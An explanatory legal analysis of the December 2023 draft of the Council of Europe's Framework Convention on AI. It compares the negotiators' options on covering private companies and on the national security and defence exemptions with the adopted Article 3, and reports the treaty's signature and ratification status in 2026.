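# The December 2023 draft of the Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence

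## What the December 2023 draft was and how it became a treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It covers how AI systems can affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's executive body, the Committee of Ministers, adopted it on 17 May 2024. Five months earlier, on 18 December 2023, the negotiators had issued a draft, document CAI(2023)28, that still had three or four competing versions of the same clause on the hardest points. The adopted text has only one version of each clause, so a reader needs the December draft to see what the states were choosing between.

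The Council of Europe is an organisation in Strasbourg, founded in 1949 and separate from the European Union. Its 46 member states include all 27 EU countries, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. It works mainly on human rights, and its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. Unlike the EU, it cannot pass laws that apply directly in its members. It drafts treaties, and a treaty binds only those that agree to it. A state that has taken on the treaty's obligations is called a Party, and the EU can become one too.

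A framework convention binds its Parties like any other treaty, but it sets out general principles and duties and leaves each Party to choose the laws or other measures that will carry them out. The negotiators noted this "framework character" in the preamble to the December draft, the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and added that further instruments might deal with specific issues later. Many articles therefore open with much the same formula, that each Party "shall adopt or maintain" measures. These measures concern "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems, which means everything people do with a system from its design to its retirement. All these duties fall on states, so a company has to do something only if a Party's own law requires it.

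### Who negotiated

The Committee of Ministers approved the creation of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) in 2021. Its task, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, was to draw up a legal instrument on AI that was based on the Council's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law and "conducive to innovation". An earlier committee, the CAHAI, had done preparatory work from December 2019. The CAI, chaired by the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, first met in April 2022 and took ten meetings to finish the treaty. Its mandate expired in 2025, and a new steering committee on digital technologies has since replaced it, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page.

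All 46 member states took part, along with the EU and eleven states from outside the organisation. According to Radio Moldova's list, seven of the eleven were from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the other four were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay became observers only in October 2023, and Australia only on 13 December 2023, five days before the draft came out. The AI news site Data Phoenix reported that 68 representatives of civil society, universities, industry and other international organisations also followed the work closely.

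### How to read the draft

The December draft has 36 articles in eight chapters. Chapter I states the purpose, defines an AI system and sets the scope, which was the main dispute. Chapter II contains two general obligations, to protect human rights and to protect democratic processes and the rule of law. Chapter III lists principles, including transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. Chapter IV covers remedies for people harmed by AI systems, and Chapter V covers risk assessment. Chapter VI, on implementation, covers topics ranging from children's rights to whistleblower protection. Chapter VII sets up a Conference of the Parties to follow the treaty's application, and Chapter VIII contains the final clauses, such as those on signature and withdrawal. The clause for federal states was still only a title followed by "to be drafted".

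Square brackets mark words on which the delegations had not yet agreed, and slashes separate competing wordings. Article 11, for instance, would have each Party "preserve health [and the environment]", which means the delegations had agreed to include health but had not yet decided whether to include the environment. Sometimes the brackets enclose a whole article, such as Article 10 on privacy.

Where the disagreement was too large to show with brackets, the draft has lettered options, each a complete alternative wording. Article 3, on scope, has two sets of them. Options A, B and C in the first set deal with private companies and research. Options A, A2, B and C in the second deal with national security, and the negotiators meant to add one of these to whichever option they chose from the first set. That gives twelve combinations, without counting the choices in brackets. Because both sets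 use the same letters, "option B" is ambiguous unless the set is specified. The draft does not attribute any of these options to a state, so readers cannot tell from it alone which government wanted what.

Text without brackets was also provisional. According to a notice on the cover, "all provisions are subject to preliminary scrutiny reservations". A scrutiny reservation means that a delegation's government is still checking the text and may still object. An unbracketed sentence in the December draft is best read as one that nobody was openly contesting that month, except in the lettered options. These were plainly the least settled words in the document, though some of them contain no brackets.

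The December draft and the minutes also number some articles differently. The Council of Europe's *8th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023), which covers the December meeting, uses an older numbering, in which scope is Article 4 and the definition of an AI system is Article 3. In the December draft and the adopted text, these are Articles 3 and 2. The numbers probably changed because the old Article 2, on the risk-based approach, was merged into Article 1. The Council of Europe's *7th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023) shows that delegations had discussed this merger, and the December draft covers the risk-based approach in Article 1(2). Subtracting one from the older number does not always give the number in the draft. Equality is Article 9 in both documents, and public consultation is Article 19 in the report but Article 20 in the draft.

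### From zero draft to adopted text

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | The CAI has an early version of the text, the "Revised Zero Draft" |
| 7 July 2023 | The CAI publishes the "Consolidated Working Draft", CAI(2023)18 |
| 24–26 October 2023 | The 7th plenary works through Chapters I to IV |
| 5–8 December 2023 | The 8th plenary finishes the second reading |
| 18 December 2023 | The December draft, CAI(2023)28, comes out |
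| 23–26 January 2024 | The 9th plenary begins the third and final reading |
| 11–14 March 2024 | The 10th plenary approves the text |
| 17 May 2024 | The Committee of Ministers adopts the treaty in Strasbourg |
| 5 September 2024 | The treaty opens for signature in Vilnius |

A "reading" is one pass by the negotiators through the whole text. The July and December documents are easy to confuse because the minutes of the December plenary still call the text under discussion the "Consolidated Working Draft". The two documents differ in authorship. The Secretariat told delegations in December that the meeting should produce a draft "prepared by the Committee, rather than by the Chair and Secretariat". The options in the December draft are therefore better evidence of what the delegations would and would not accept than anything in the July text.

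In January 2024, Schneider asked delegations to make no new proposals and not to reopen the settled passages, printed in black, so that they could look for compromises on the passages in red. The Council of Europe's *9th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2024) nonetheless lists questions on more than a dozen points, starting with scope. Earlier that month, the Secretariat had circulated a first version of the Explanatory Report, the official commentary on the treaty. The commentary helps readers understand the articles but is not an authoritative interpretation of them.

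After the CAI approved the treaty in March, the Committee of Ministers sent it to the Council's Parliamentary Assembly on 20 March, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. The Assembly must give an opinion before the ministers can adopt a treaty, but it cannot rewrite one.

### The Drafting Group and what outsiders could see

A smaller Drafting Group, in which some delegations had no seat, did much of the detailed work. It met during the plenary weeks and informally between them. The group revised the articles in response to written comments and to proposals from the full committee, which then discussed the revisions.

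The Council's officials knew that this left some delegations at a disadvantage. In October 2023 Schneider and the CAI's bureau held a separate meeting for those outside the group. For the December plenary they also reversed the usual order, with the Drafting Group meeting for the first two days and the full committee for the last two. Hanne Juncher, the director responsible, presented this as the best way to let the other delegations be heard. This helped somewhat, but the full committee received the new version of all eight chapters only the day before its session began, and had two days to consider them.

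People outside the CAI had less access to the later drafts. The December draft appears to be the last version that the Council of Europe officially published before the committee approved the treaty in March. The Drafting Group had a revised text ready by 19 January, and by the final meeting there was a third revision, which the Council of Europe's *10th Meeting, Agenda* (2024) marks "confidential". When civil society groups called for changes to the treaty's scope in ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States* (2024), dated 5 March, they linked to the December draft, which was by then eleven weeks old. Members of delegations had better access. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog, sat in the EU delegation, and on the eve of the last meeting he could comment on the draft "as it stands now", which he feared might prove a missed opportunity.

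### The objection from the human rights institutions

The sharpest complaint on record about the procedure came at the end, after the March plenary had finished going through the text. ENNHRI, the European network of national human rights institutions (independent public bodies that promote and monitor human rights in each country), made a statement of concern about the contents of the draft and "the manner of its examination in the CAI". The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group that had observed the talks, joined the statement. Equinet, the network of national equality bodies, joined it in part.

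The Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2024) records that the committee "took note" in reply, a phrase that commits nobody to anything. The report gives no answer on the substance of either complaint.

Equinet followed with its own observations on 15 March. Equinet (2024) regretted that the final text lacked "critical elements" that the CAHAI had agreed and the Committee of Ministers had approved, and asked for the meeting report to mention explicitly that it had submitted observations. It was polite about the process and accepted that there were practical limits to what could change so late. The Secretariat's report, dated 2 September 2024, three days before the signing ceremony, mentions Equinet only in a parenthesis, as having partly joined ENNHRI.

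The observers could send written comments throughout, and the Secretariat circulated the draft commentary to them in January. But the overnight turnaround in December and the confidential revisions of early 2024 suggest that ENNHRI's complaint about procedure was fair, at least about how little time and openness the last stages allowed.

### Where the treaty stands in December 2026

Nine states and the EU signed in Vilnius on the first day, among them the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and Norway. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Switzerland, whose ambassador had chaired the talks, did not sign until March 2025. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed 21 that October. Six of the eleven states outside the Council of Europe that negotiated the treaty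 have not signed: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru.

Signing shows an intention to join, but a signatory becomes a Party only by ratifying. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Once it has them, three months must pass, and the treaty enters into force on the first day of the following month. It has two ratifications so far. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Bosnia and Herzegovina became the first member state to ratify on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The November list, whose latest entry is dated 9 November, shows no further step on this treaty.

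The treaty is therefore not in force. It needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from member states, and even if all three came this month, it could not take effect before 1 April 2027. The EU's ratification counts towards the five required in total but not towards the three required from member states, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. None of the 27 EU countries has signed in its own name, because the EU signed on behalf of them all. Unless one of them joins separately, the missing member-state ratifications have to come from the 19 members outside the EU. Fifteen of those have signed, but fourteen of the fifteen have yet to ratify.

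## Whether the treaty would cover private companies

Many of the AI systems that affect people's rights belong to private companies, and the early drafts of the treaty covered them. In January 2023, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applied to activities throughout an AI system's lifecycle, "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". Another article required each Party to ensure that AI in listed essential services, including employment, complied with the human rights duties that Party's law already placed on public bodies and companies.

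By July the explicit reference to private actors was gone. The scope clause in the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, without mentioning who builds or uses them. Vladislava Stoyanova (2025), a legal scholar at Lund University, argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the drafters gave up regulating companies directly at this point. Her evidence includes the deletion of the January definitions of an AI "provider" and an AI "user". Her claim seems too strong as a reading of the scope clause, because a clause that names no actors does not exclude companies. The chair and the Secretariat wrote the January draft, and an asterisk marks the July clause as their proposal, which the CAI had not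 yet discussed, so neither text shows what governments had agreed.

### The three private-sector options

Option A on the private sector in the Council of Europe's December 2023 draft repeats the July clause with small wording changes. Under this option, the treaty "shall apply" to activities within the lifecycle of any AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whoever carries them out. A government would have the same duties regarding a bank's credit scoring as regarding its own tax office's software.

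Private-sector option B applies the treaty only to the activities of "public authorities or entities acting on their behalf". In a separate paragraph on private entities, each Party "undertakes to take appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention". That paragraph does not define appropriate steps or set a date for them.

Private-sector option C opens with A's scope, almost word for word, and then takes part of it back in two implementing clauses meant for Chapter VI. For public authorities and those acting for them, a Party must take "all appropriate measures, including legislation" to bring their AI activities into line with the treaty. For private entities, it "undertakes to take steps to address progressively risks and impacts". (The options also differ on research, which was a separate dispute.)

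An earlier human rights treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights of 1966, also uses the word "progressively". States undertake to achieve rights such as health and education progressively because no government could deliver them at once. The word fits AI companies less well, because hospitals and schools take years to fund, while banning discriminatory hiring software mostly depends on whether a legislature is willing to do it.

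Option C, though it looks much like option B, applies the treaty to a company's AI from the first day and gives the government leeway only on timing. Under B, the treaty does not apply to the company's AI at all, and the government makes a looser promise about it. Both options still measure the government's steps against the treaty itself. Steps under B are for the treaty's "realisation", while those under C must accord with its requirements.

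Delegations at the December plenary also asked whether to add an "opt-out", according to the Council of Europe's *8th Plenary Meeting* (2023). Under an opt-out, the treaty would cover companies unless a government declared otherwise. The draft released ten days later has no opt-out, but the version that delegations received before the last meeting in March included more than one, according to a report for the Council of Europe by Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, the Parliamentary Assembly's rapporteur. One set strict conditions and still required a government that opted out to take steps on private-sector risks. Ævarsdóttir preferred private-sector option A but would have accepted this opt-out.

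### Who wanted what

The official record does not show which governments took which side. When Stoyanova asked the CAI's Secretariat about the preparatory papers, it replied in April 2025 that states' positions were not publicly accessible. Ævarsdóttir mentions only "some negotiating States" that would not accept equal coverage. Further detail is available only from leaks, press reports and later interviews.

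The American position is the best documented. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) quotes a leaked US proposal to limit the treaty to the use of AI "by or on behalf of the Party". A government could then opt in to covering companies by making a public declaration. Euractiv's reporter found this unusual, since countries normally declare what they want to be exempt from. An opt-in would spare the United States the embarrassment of declaring an exemption.

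*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) supports the leak and helps to explain it, drawing on 2025 interviews with seven people, including a government negotiator, a European Commission official and two members of the CAI's bureau. US negotiators insisted from the beginning that they could accept binding rules only on public-sector use of AI. Congress had passed no general AI law, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. The negotiators could make an exception for government contractors because Congress had already given the executive authority over them.

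Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the United States, according to Hoxtell. The law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* adds Israel to the group. It also reports that these governments threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies, and that the dispute brought the January 2024 plenary to a stalemate. The CAI's published minutes neither confirm nor rule out the threat.

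The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted the treaty to cover companies by default. Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector* reported in January 2024 that the Commission would oppose the American exemption because of the risks to human rights in the private sector. The Commission also offered a time-limited opt-out from certain obligations as a compromise, according to the National Law Review. An opt-in and an opt-out can leave a government in the same legal position, but with an opt-out, companies are covered unless the government publicly exempts them.

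The EU's own AI Act, which was nearly complete, would bind companies in the EU whatever the treaty contained, and this limited what the EU had at stake. Hoxtell, relying partly on press reports, writes that Germany, France, Spain and at least five other member states put broad participation ahead of an ambitious text.

Civil society groups wanted the treaty to cover the public and private sectors equally. In an open letter of March 2024, they warned against giving companies "a blank check". In another letter, to US Secretary of State Antony Blinken, campaigners suggested that the United States take an exception for itself if its domestic law was a problem, rather than "ask every other nation at the table to sacrifice safeguards". The EDPS also objected that a treaty limited to public authorities would contradict the CAI's mandate to write one that cut across sectors.

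Industry was quieter. Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the International Chamber of Commerce were among the participants, but private-sector attendance dropped considerably after the July 2023 draft. Companies mainly asked for consistency with the AI Act and with the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. According to Hoxtell, industry was quieter because American companies expected no new rules from the treaty and European ones would have to follow the AI Act anyway.

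### What Article 3(1) requires

The Drafting Group produced the final wording at the very end of the talks, and the full committee did not meaningfully discuss it, as Ævarsdóttir complained. Article 3(1) of the adopted text opens with the wide scope of private-sector options A and C, then adds "as follows" and divides that scope in two, much as option B did.

Subparagraph (a) comes from private-sector option B and is mandatory. Each Party "shall apply this Convention" to the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors acting on their behalf. The Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024) interprets both terms broadly. A public authority is any public-law body, from a ministry to a municipality, or any private person exercising official powers. The private actors include companies working under a contract with a public authority.

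Subparagraph (b) deals with all other private actors. Each Party "shall address risks and impacts" arising from their AI activities, in a manner "conforming with the object and purpose of this Convention". The phrase "risks and impacts" comes from C, but the negotiators dropped C's "progressively", so the duty is firmer than in either B or C. The standard is looser, however, because a government no longer has to work towards the treaty's own requirements. It only has to act in line with the treaty's general aim that AI activities be consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

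According to the Explanatory Report, addressing a risk requires a Party to adopt or maintain measures, not just acknowledge the risk. The report accepts "administrative and voluntary measures" as well as laws, so a government could in principle rely on a non-binding code of conduct for companies.

Each Party must also declare, when it signs or ratifies, how it will meet this duty. It can either apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, including the principles, remedies and rules on risk assessment, or take "other appropriate measures". Option B has similar wording, "appropriate steps", but none of the December options requires a declaration. The closest precedent for that requirement is the US proposal that Euractiv saw in 2023.

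The adopted text gives every Party a duty over private companies but makes it optional to apply Chapters II to VI to them. Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in prevailed, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) likewise treats applying the treaty's obligations to companies as optional. This is correct for Chapters II to VI but too broad for the clause as a whole, because under the US proposal a government that did not opt in would have had no duty over private companies at all.

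The treaty also lets a Party amend its declaration "at any time", which none of the December options provided for. The drafters apparently had improvement in mind, since they expect the approaches of Parties that chose other measures "to develop over time". Option C's idea of gradual progress survives in this commentary, though not in the treaty. But nothing in Article 3 stops a Party from ceasing to apply Chapters II to VI to private companies after a change of government.

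The other new element is a no-derogation clause, which says that a Party carrying out subparagraph (b) may not derogate from or limit its existing international obligations to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This matters most for Council of Europe members, because the European Court of Human Rights already requires them to protect people against some abuses by private actors. The clause adds no protection where a state has no such obligation.

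The two options in the declaration probably differ in coverage, though Stoyanova finds them hard to tell apart. Under either option, a Party may use existing laws, guidance or industry agreements. But a Party that applies Chapters II to VI needs some measure under each chapter, including remedies for people harmed by a company's system, whereas one that chooses other measures could concentrate on preventing harm and argue that it owes nothing more specific. Both must report on their private-sector measures within two years of becoming Parties, a duty the negotiators added as part of the same compromise.

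### A hiring system and a welfare contract

Suppose a company uses an AI system to sort its own job applicants, and the system marks down people over fifty. The same company then wins a contract to score welfare claims for a ministry. The Explanatory Report lists both recruitment and the distribution of welfare benefits among the uses of AI whose adverse impacts could become human rights violations. What the state has to do depends on the text:

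| Text | The company's own hiring | Scoring welfare claims for the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Private-sector option A | Apply the whole treaty | Apply the whole treaty |
| Private-sector option B | Take "appropriate steps" | Apply the whole treaty |
| Private-sector option C | Address the risks "progressively" | Take all appropriate measures, including legislation |
| Adopted text | Address the risks, through Chapters II to VI or other appropriate measures | Apply the whole treaty, whatever the declaration |

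The texts differ little for a welfare claimant dealing with a public authority. The dispute was about people dealing with private companies, such as a job applicant. Under Option A, the state would have to make remedies available if the applicant's rights were violated. Under the adopted text, a state can choose other measures, and the applicant might then have only a voluntary code to rely on.

It is not always clear which of the two columns a case belongs in. If the company had built its scoring software for private customers before the ministry bought it, the treaty would plainly cover the ministry's use, but it is less clear that the company designed the software on the ministry's behalf. Stoyanova notes that the meaning of "on behalf" could be disputed.

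### More members or stronger duties

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly criticised the separate treatment of the private sector in Opinion 303, which it adopted on 18 April 2024, a month before the ministers adopted the treaty. The Assembly called this treatment a "significant loophole" and "far from ideal for legal certainty", and argued that it went against the principle that states must protect people from human rights abuses by private actors. ENNHRI, the network of human rights institutions, had warned in March of "an important protection gap".

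The Assembly proposed eleven amendments, but none to Article 3(1). Ævarsdóttir thought reopening the compromise was unrealistic. The Assembly instead called on all member states to commit in their declarations to applying Chapters II to VI to private actors. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *The Forum welcomes the first-ever international legally binding treaty on AI* (2024) contains a similar appeal to the signatories.

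The argument for the compromise is that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members. Schneider, the CAI's chair, has argued that AI governance had to be "binding yet flexible", so that governments could fit the obligations to their own legal systems. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* also links the compromise to the need to keep the support of Canada, Japan and the United States. Even the Assembly accepted that the treaty's value would lie partly in its global reach.

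All five governments that reportedly threatened to stay out of the treaty have signed it, so the bargain worked as a way to get signatures. But none of the five has ratified it, and Hoxtell considers US ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. The EU and its allies on this point therefore weakened the text to accommodate states that it does not yet bind. They also weakened it for everyone, because European governments that could have accepted private-sector option A now have the same choice as the United States.

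The conditional opt-out that Ævarsdóttir described looks like the better compromise. It would have covered companies in every country whose government did not opt out, while still giving the United States a way to sign. The adopted text allows only one kind of reservation, for federal states, so a reservation would not have served the same purpose. The public record does not show whether the United States would have accepted an opt-out.

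### The declarations so far

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* lists declarations by Norway, Ukraine and the EU. Norway declared on the day it signed that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. Ukraine declared in May 2025 that it would take "other appropriate measures", which is not what the Assembly had asked member states to do. Ukraine can still amend its declaration.

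The EU made its declaration when it ratified the treaty in May 2026. The text, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025), commits the EU to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. The EU will do this "through the implementation of" the AI Act, and other EU law may contribute. This wording appears to exclude a company that builds a system in the EU only for export, although under the treaty a system's lifecycle begins with design.

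The promise also gives people no more protection than the AI Act does. The Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, but in 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a job applicant in the EU has to rely mainly on older rules, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

Bosnia and Herzegovina had to make its declaration by the time it ratified in October, but the database, which may not be up to date, lists none. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel signed without a declaration. Article 3 lets them wait until they ratify, so the governments that pressed for the choice have not yet had to make it.

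## The exemptions for national security and defence

Article 3(1) of the adopted text covers public authorities in full, whatever a Party declares about companies. Two later paragraphs exempt much of what governments do with AI. Article 3(2) does not require a Party to apply the treaty to activities related to its national security, and Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether.

The early drafts had narrower exemptions. In January 2023, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (2023) excluded AI used for national defence but not AI used for national security, so an intelligence service would have had the same duties as any other public authority. A separate article allowed restrictions on the rights to redress and human review, but only if the restrictions were made by law and were necessary and proportionate.

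The scope clause in the Council of Europe's July 2023 text did not exempt national security or defence. The text mentioned them only at the start of Chapter III, among the grounds on which a Party could limit the treaty's principles as far as its domestic law and international obligations already allowed. A security service might have used this provision to keep a system secret, but the chapters on remedies and risk assessment had no such exception. Both the scope clause and the Chapter III provision were only proposals by the chair.

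By October, delegations were debating security "exemptions, exceptions or limitations", according to the Council of Europe's report on that month's plenary. A limitation narrows a duty, while an exemption removes it. The December draft no longer contained the sentence in Chapter III and instead covered security in Article 3, on scope.

### The four security options

Options A and A2 for the national security exemption in the Council of Europe's December 2023 draft are nearly the same. Under both, a Party need not apply the treaty to AI activities that serve its "essential" national security interests, if those activities comply with international law, including human rights law. Option A also requires respect for "democratic institutions and processes". It names foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence as examples of exempt work, which A2 does only in square brackets. A2 leaves the decommissioning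 of systems out of the exemption, so a Party would have had to apply the treaty when it retired an intelligence system but not while it used one.

Under security option B, which names no exempt activities, nothing in the treaty would limit a Party's ability to take measures "that it determines are necessary" to protect its national security. The words "it determines" leave the judgement to the government. Article XXI of the GATT, the 1947 tariff agreement, similarly allows action that a state "considers necessary" for its essential security interests. A World Trade Organization panel held in 2019 that it could still review some aspects of a state's use of that clause. Option B is looser, because it omits "essential", and the AI treaty has no court or panel to conduct such a review.

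Security option C is the narrowest. A Party may "restrict the application of provisions", which suggests going through the treaty article by article. The AI activity must also be necessary to protect an essential interest, and other governments could dispute whether it is, because the option does not name the Party as the judge. But option C also has a gap, because the necessity test applies to the AI activity and not to the restriction. A security service that needed face recognition could drop the risk assessment without showing that the assessment interfered with its work.

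| Text | What a Party may set aside | "Essential" interests only | Necessity | Intelligence work named | Compliance with international law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security option A | The whole treaty | Yes | No test | Yes | A condition ("if") |
| Security option A2 | The whole treaty | Yes | No test | In brackets | A condition ("if") |
| Security option B | Whatever would limit its security measures | No | The Party decides | No | Measures must be "consistent" with it |
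| Security option C | Particular provisions | Yes | Required; no judge named | No | A condition ("if") |
| Article 3(2), adopted | The whole treaty | No | No test | No | "With the understanding that" |

### Who wanted the exemption

On security, according to Hoxtell's interviewees, the United States and the European Commission roughly swapped the positions they had taken on private companies. American officials wanted the treaty to cover security uses of AI so that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. They also thought that democracies setting a global norm should not exempt themselves on security grounds.

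The Commission had no mandate from the EU's member states to agree to this. Its 2021 proposal for the AI Act had excluded military uses but not mentioned national security. Member states insisted on excluding that too, citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to them. Once they prevailed on the AI Act, the Commission took the same position on the convention, and the United States eventually gave way.

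The American half of this account rests on two interviews. The European half has some separate support. In *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), Babická and Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists write that the European Commission lobbied to exclude systems developed exclusively for national security and defence. The argument about China is weaker than it sounds, because a state that did not negotiate the treaty can join only if every existing Party consents. This rule does not weaken the argument about norms.

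The Council of Europe's report on the January 2024 plenary shows that security and defence were both still under discussion when the third reading began. On 23 February, less than three weeks before the final meeting, the Italian news agency ANSA (2024) still listed the security exemption among the unresolved points.

### What Article 3(2) took from each option

The treaty's final wording (Council of Europe, 2024) includes elements of all four security options. "Shall not be required to apply" comes from Options A and A2. "Its national security interests", without "essential", matches Option B. "Activities within the lifecycle" is in Option C, and "democratic institutions and processes" is in Option A.

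Most of these choices made the exemption wider. Without the word "essential", other governments can no longer object that an interest is too minor to count. An activity also no longer has to protect that interest, but only has to be "related to" its protection. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report describes the lifecycle of an AI system as including data collection and model building. A Party could therefore exempt the collection of photographs to train a system that its security service would use only later.

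Dropping the mention of intelligence work probably changed little, because option A gave it only as an example and intelligence plainly relates to national security. The addition of "its" may matter more. Option A required respect for democratic institutions in general, whereas Article 3(2) refers to a Party's respect for "its" democratic institutions. An AI-run campaign to manipulate a foreign election would arguably have failed option A's condition, but under the adopted wording only other rules of international law restrict such a campaign.

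### A condition or an assumption

Under security options A, A2 and C, the exemption depended on lawful conduct. If a security service used AI in breach of human rights law, the exemption would no longer cover that activity, and the treaty's duties on remedies and risk assessment would apply to it. The adopted text replaces "if" with "with the understanding that", which lawyers could read in two ways.

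The wording can still set a condition. When someone gives permission on the understanding that another person will behave, the permission usually lapses if that person does not. Stoyanova explains that treaty terms take their ordinary meaning in the light of the treaty's purpose, which here is to make AI activities "fully consistent" with human rights. The preamble also opposes unlawful surveillance, so it would be strange if a service kept its exemption while carrying out such surveillance. The French text adds a little support for this reading because it follows "étant entendu que" with the present tense, "sont menées" (are conducted), and French treaties use the present tense to impose duties. In the same article, "Chaque Partie applique" corresponds to "Each Party shall apply".

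On the other reading, the Parties merely recorded an assumption that their security services act lawfully. Three of the negotiators' four options used "if", but they chose other wording. Drafting history is only a supplementary guide to a treaty's meaning, but a change this deliberate is hard to ignore. The Explanatory Report also fits this reading better. It states that security activities "must nevertheless" comply with international law, but it attributes that duty to other human rights treaties. The only condition it mentions for the exemption is the link to national security.

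The second reading is more convincing. An unlawful operation remains unlawful under the other treaties, but the government keeps its exemption from this one. The practical loss is probably modest, since someone would first have had to prove the breach, by which time the harm would be done. But the wording "if" would have given governments a reason to check that a system was legal before relying on the exemption.

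All four options in the December draft already referred to human rights law, and three made compliance a condition. The "understanding", which Hoxtell counts as a victory for civil society, therefore does not look like one. Campaigners may still have helped to get the reference into the earlier proposals, or to keep it from being removed in the last weeks.

### Contractors, dual-use systems and ordinary policing

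The exemption depends on an activity's purpose, not on who carries it out. According to paragraph 32 of the Explanatory Report, it applies "regardless of the type of entities" involved, so it can also cover a company that builds a surveillance system for an intelligence agency. By the same logic, not everything an intelligence agency does is exempt. The treaty would presumably apply if the agency used AI to run its payroll.

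The treaty covers dual-use systems, which have both security and other uses, to the extent that their intended uses are unrelated to national security. A government therefore cannot exempt an entire system just because one of its customers is a spy agency. It is less clear whether the treaty covers work that serves both uses, such as training the underlying model.

According to the commentary, the treaty also covers regular law enforcement, including work against "threats to public security", but only insofar as national security interests "are not at stake". Stoyanova notes that the commentary thereby distinguishes public security from national security. Terrorism, however, is both a crime and a threat to national security, and neither the treaty nor the commentary defines when a police investigation becomes a security matter. In practice, the government will decide this first. The limits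 on dual use and policing are only in the commentary, which a Party could ignore more easily than the treaty itself.

### National defence

The December draft had only one proposal on defence, and it was not in brackets. Under it, the treaty would not apply to activities within the lifecycle of AI systems "used for purposes pertaining to national defence". This was close to the January 2023 wording.

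Article 3(4) of the adopted text is shorter and broader: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The drafters took the sentence from Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's Statute, its founding treaty, and replaced the organisation's name with "this Convention". The draft proposal depended on how a system was used, whereas "matters" can also include buying a system or planning for one that does not yet exist.

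The defence exclusion in Article 3(4) differs from the national security exemption in two ways. A Party may choose to apply the treaty to its security services, but defence is outside the treaty for every Party. Article 3(4) also does not mention human rights law, even as an understanding. Paragraph 36 of the Explanatory Report adds only that the exclusion does not place military AI outside international law. A government therefore has a reason to classify borderline cases, such as military intelligence, as defence.

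Babická and Giacomin argue that the Statute did not require the drafters to make the defence exemption this broad. In their reading, Article 1(d) keeps the organisation out of matters such as military spending, alliances and the conduct of operations, while other articles give it responsibility for human rights. The European Convention on Human Rights allows states to suspend some rights in wartime, which would be pointless if it did not apply in wartime. They also point out that military technology often finds civilian uses later. The commentary has no dual-use rule for defence like the one for security, though a former army system used by the police would hardly still be a matter of national defence.

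### One face-recognition system with three users

Suppose a government buys one face-recognition system for three services. The police use it to match shop camera footage of a thief with photographs of people they have previously arrested. This is ordinary law enforcement by a public authority, so the whole treaty applies. The state needs oversight and accountability measures, a way for someone wrongly identified to complain, and an assessment of the system's risks.

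If the intelligence service uses the same system to follow a suspected foreign agent through a railway station, the government need not apply the treaty, under Article 3(2). Other human rights law still limits the surveillance, but the treaty then requires neither a risk assessment nor a remedy. Under security option C, the government would have had to assert that the surveillance was necessary. It could then have restricted the transparency provisions while keeping those on risk assessment.

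If a country's army uses an AI system at a checkpoint in a conflict zone, Article 3(4) automatically excludes that use from the convention, so the government has no choice to make. The laws of war still apply, and human rights law may too.

A harder case would arise if the police searched for the organiser of a protest because the intelligence service suspected foreign funding. The officers and the software would be the same as in the theft case, but the government could argue that national security was at stake. The person in the photograph would probably never learn that it had done so.

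### Whether other human rights law fills the gap

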